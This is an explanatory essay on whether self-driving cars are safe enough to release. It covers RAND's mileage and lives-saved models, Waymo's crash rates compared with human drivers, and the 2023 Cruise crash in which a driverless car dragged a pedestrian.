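Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur. If one person dies along the way, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

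| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore learn a lot about ordinary crashes before release, but very little about deaths. The traffic death rate that self-driving cars are compared against also changes over time. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Developers keep changing the software too, so miles driven with older versions may be poor evidence about the latest one.

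Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test driving with simulation and other tests, but they expected some uncertainty to remain whatever developers did. They suggested pilot studies before wide release, and regulations that officials would revise at scheduled reviews as evidence came in.

### RAND's forecast

If nobody can prove safety before release, regulators have to decide how much apparent safety is enough. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for comparing the choices. The user specifies how quickly self-driving cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade old ones, how much people travel, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The model doesn't predict these inputs, but uses them to estimate deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars.

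Their companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, used the model to compare releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across about 500 scenarios. According to the results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years. The long-term difference ranged from negligible to more than half a million lives.

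RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares the lives saved by 2070 in two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of American miles after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, saving 580,000 lives.

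All 500 scenarios come from one model and a range of inputs that its authors chose, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and had worked on Google's cars. It stated that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

### What drives the result

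A much simpler model shows where the lives come from. Suppose D people would die each year without self-driving cars. In year t, the cars drive a share aₜ of all miles and are safer than human drivers by a fraction sₜ. Then

$$\text{lives saved} = \sum_t D\,a_t\,s_t$$

If D stays at 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the American figure for 2016, and adoption and safety grow linearly, RAND's early-release scenario saves 780,000 lives and its later-release scenario saves 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but early release again saves almost twice as many lives. The other rows below change one assumption at a time.

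| What happens | Lives saved, 2020–2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 780,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Release in 2020, but the cars never become more than 10% safer | 90,000 |
| Release in 2020, but the cars are 50% more dangerous at first | 760,000 |
| Release in 2020, then a ban from 2025 until nearly perfect cars return in 2045 | 280,000 |
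| Release in 2026 at 90% safer | 770,000 |

The cars' initial 10% safety advantage contributes little to the lives saved by early release. Only about 7% of those lives are saved before 2035, when few people own the cars. Nearly all the benefit comes from cars that are 90% safer and have had 20 more years to spread than if release had waited. If the cars never improved, early release would save fewer lives than waiting.

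RAND expected the cars to improve mainly by driving more miles, on more roads and in more kinds of weather, which would give the learning algorithms more experience. Small test fleets were collecting that experience slowly. Wide release would therefore make later cars safer, and this gain would outweigh the early harm, just as the gains on later trips can outweigh the risk of trying the short road.

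The safety benefit also depends on how much people travel. If self-driving cars were 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in their users' travel would cancel the benefit. If they were 90% safer, their users would have to travel ten times as far to cancel it.

### Where the forecast could fail

The weakest assumption in the case for early release is that cars need wide use to improve quickly. As the last row of the table shows, if developers could reach 90% safety by about 2026 with simulation and small fleets, waiting would save as many lives as releasing the cars in 2020. This result relies on RAND's assumption that people take up safer cars faster. Without it, even a one-year wait would save fewer lives than early release. *The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that waiting can come close to early release if cars improve quickly without wide use, but judges this implausible.

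A bad crash could also turn the public against the technology. In the simple model, early release would turn out worse than waiting until 2040 if a crash in 2025 led to a 20-year ban. Early release would still be the better choice unless the chance of such a ban was above about 76%. Kalra warned that a backlash could halt the whole industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

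Early cars might also be less safe than their makers believe. If they started out 50% more dangerous than human drivers but still became 90% safer by 2035, about 1,800 additional people would die in the first five years or so. Far more lives would be saved in the long run, but those 1,800 deaths would be harm during training, and the victims might not be the people who benefit.

Regulators could hardly detect such an error by counting deaths before the cars are released. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, test cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that their death rate is 10% below that of human drivers. For cars that are 75% safer, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. The policy that saves the most lives in RAND's model depends on the 10% claim, which takes almost 90 times as much driving to check. RAND conceded that there was no accepted method for telling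 whether a car was safer than a human driver.

Self-driving cars may not be acceptable even if they reduce total deaths. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Phil Koopman (2025) argues that other things matter too, including shifting risk from one group to another, driving that would count as negligent in a human, and behaviour that destroys trust. RAND's model counts a pedestrian's death and a drunk driver's death equally, and does not account for whether either of them agreed to the risk.

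### The crash record so far

The best evidence comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Since 2021, American companies have had to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate.

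*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examines 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving vehicles. The companies had to report even a scratch, whereas human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

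Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The results vary by place and by type of crash. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers did. The gap was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes, its rate was 3% above the human one. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, although chance could explain that difference. The three crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian are too few to support a conclusion about either.

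Waymo's own safety page covers more than five times the distance, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The two sources agree closely on injuries.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

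The two analyses reach similar results by nearly opposite methods. Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo's most minor crashes, while Waymo kept every crash with an alleged injury and raised the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

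Waymo's larger sample shows more about crash types. The middle column gives the number of injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

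Injury comparisons overstate the benefit to an individual passenger because many self-driving cars have nobody inside to be hurt. In the preprint, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car can do better than that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

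The results also apply only to Waymo's cars on the roads it has chosen. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in 50 million miles, but that distance is too short for the result to be strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is about twice the rate in RAND's calculation, partly because the human rate here counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. A fleet with the same rate as these drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

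Waymo's later figures are more informative but combine deaths with serious injuries. They show about three crashes causing death or serious injury, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. A few serious crashes may be missing, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report.

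At the human rate in the preprint, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had only a 0.25% chance of doing as well. If all three were fatal, that chance would be 15%, which would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer. The comparison is rough in either case because the human rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of streets.

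*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a guide to comparing crash rates written partly by Waymo and Cruise employees, advises caution in inferring a low death rate from a low injury rate, because minor crashes do not necessarily have the same causes as severe ones. A fleet could avoid thousands of minor collisions at junctions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

Waymo's fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), and has been adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would have passed RAND's 275 million in July 2026. RAND's test also requires that nobody died over that distance and that the cars' safety stayed the same throughout.

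### What one crash taught and cost

In October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath.

Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not when a person is under the car. Engineers can recreate such a situation in a simulator once they know about it, as with the ice and the lorry. In this case, much of the harm involved in finding out fell on the injured woman, who had not agreed to take part in any test.

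Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. The federal safety regulator later announced a consent order with the company because Cruise had failed to report the crash fully. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole programmes.

Unlike the robot, which can go back to the safe road after a crash, Cruise lost its service because of one crash and the way it handled the aftermath. Other companies could learn from the crash, but Cruise could no longer apply the lesson on the road.

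The damage did not spread to the whole industry, although Kalra had feared it would. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9 million miles in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. A backlash can evidently stop one company without stopping its competitors, but a worse crash, or one involving the market leader, might have a wider effect.

### How the forecast has held up

RAND's example was far too optimistic about adoption. It assumed that Americans would be buying self-driving cars in 2020 and that these cars would drive 80% of miles in 2060. Growth in a straight line would bring the share to 12% in 2026. New products usually spread more slowly than that at first, but Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year is less than 0.01% of American driving. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 55 crashes involving serious injury or death since the service began.

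The evidence so far supports Kalra and Paddock's warning about road tests. After six years of public service, the published comparisons still don't show whether the fleet that appears safest has a lower death rate than human drivers. The evidence also supports RAND's view that self-driving cars can prevent many injuries long before they are perfect.

The evidence gives much less support to the idea that cars need wide release to become safe. A 2017 study found that Google's cars, then mostly under human supervision, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The newer figure for Waymo's driverless cars is 68% fewer crashes, after far more driving. The comparison may understate progress, since the later cars had no human to take over and drove in more difficult places. Even so, Waymo achieved most of its advantage while driving a tiny fraction of the country's miles, which is close to the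 condition that *The Enemy of Good* described as implausible.

Some data suggest that self-driving cars are learning on the road. Waymo's crash rate in the preprint fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but with only 16 crashes in 2023, the drop could be chance. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. In June 2025, federal rules stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage, which could lower some reported rates without any change in the driving.

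A company may discover a problem through more driving and still fail to fix it. Waymo changed its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that such incidents continued, and that in November federal regulators were investigating whether the fix had worked. The investigation covers nearly 2,900 cars. A software update can correct a fault across a whole fleet at once, but if the update doesn't work, every car still has the fault. Crash figures also don't include illegally passing a stopped bus unless the car hits someone.

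RAND's central recommendation remains untested, because Waymo did not release a car that was only 10% safer than human drivers and let it improve in public. Over their first 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had a measured safety advantage much closer to RAND's 75% standard. Cruise may have come closer to releasing its cars early, but nobody can say how safe they were without knowing how many miles they drove.
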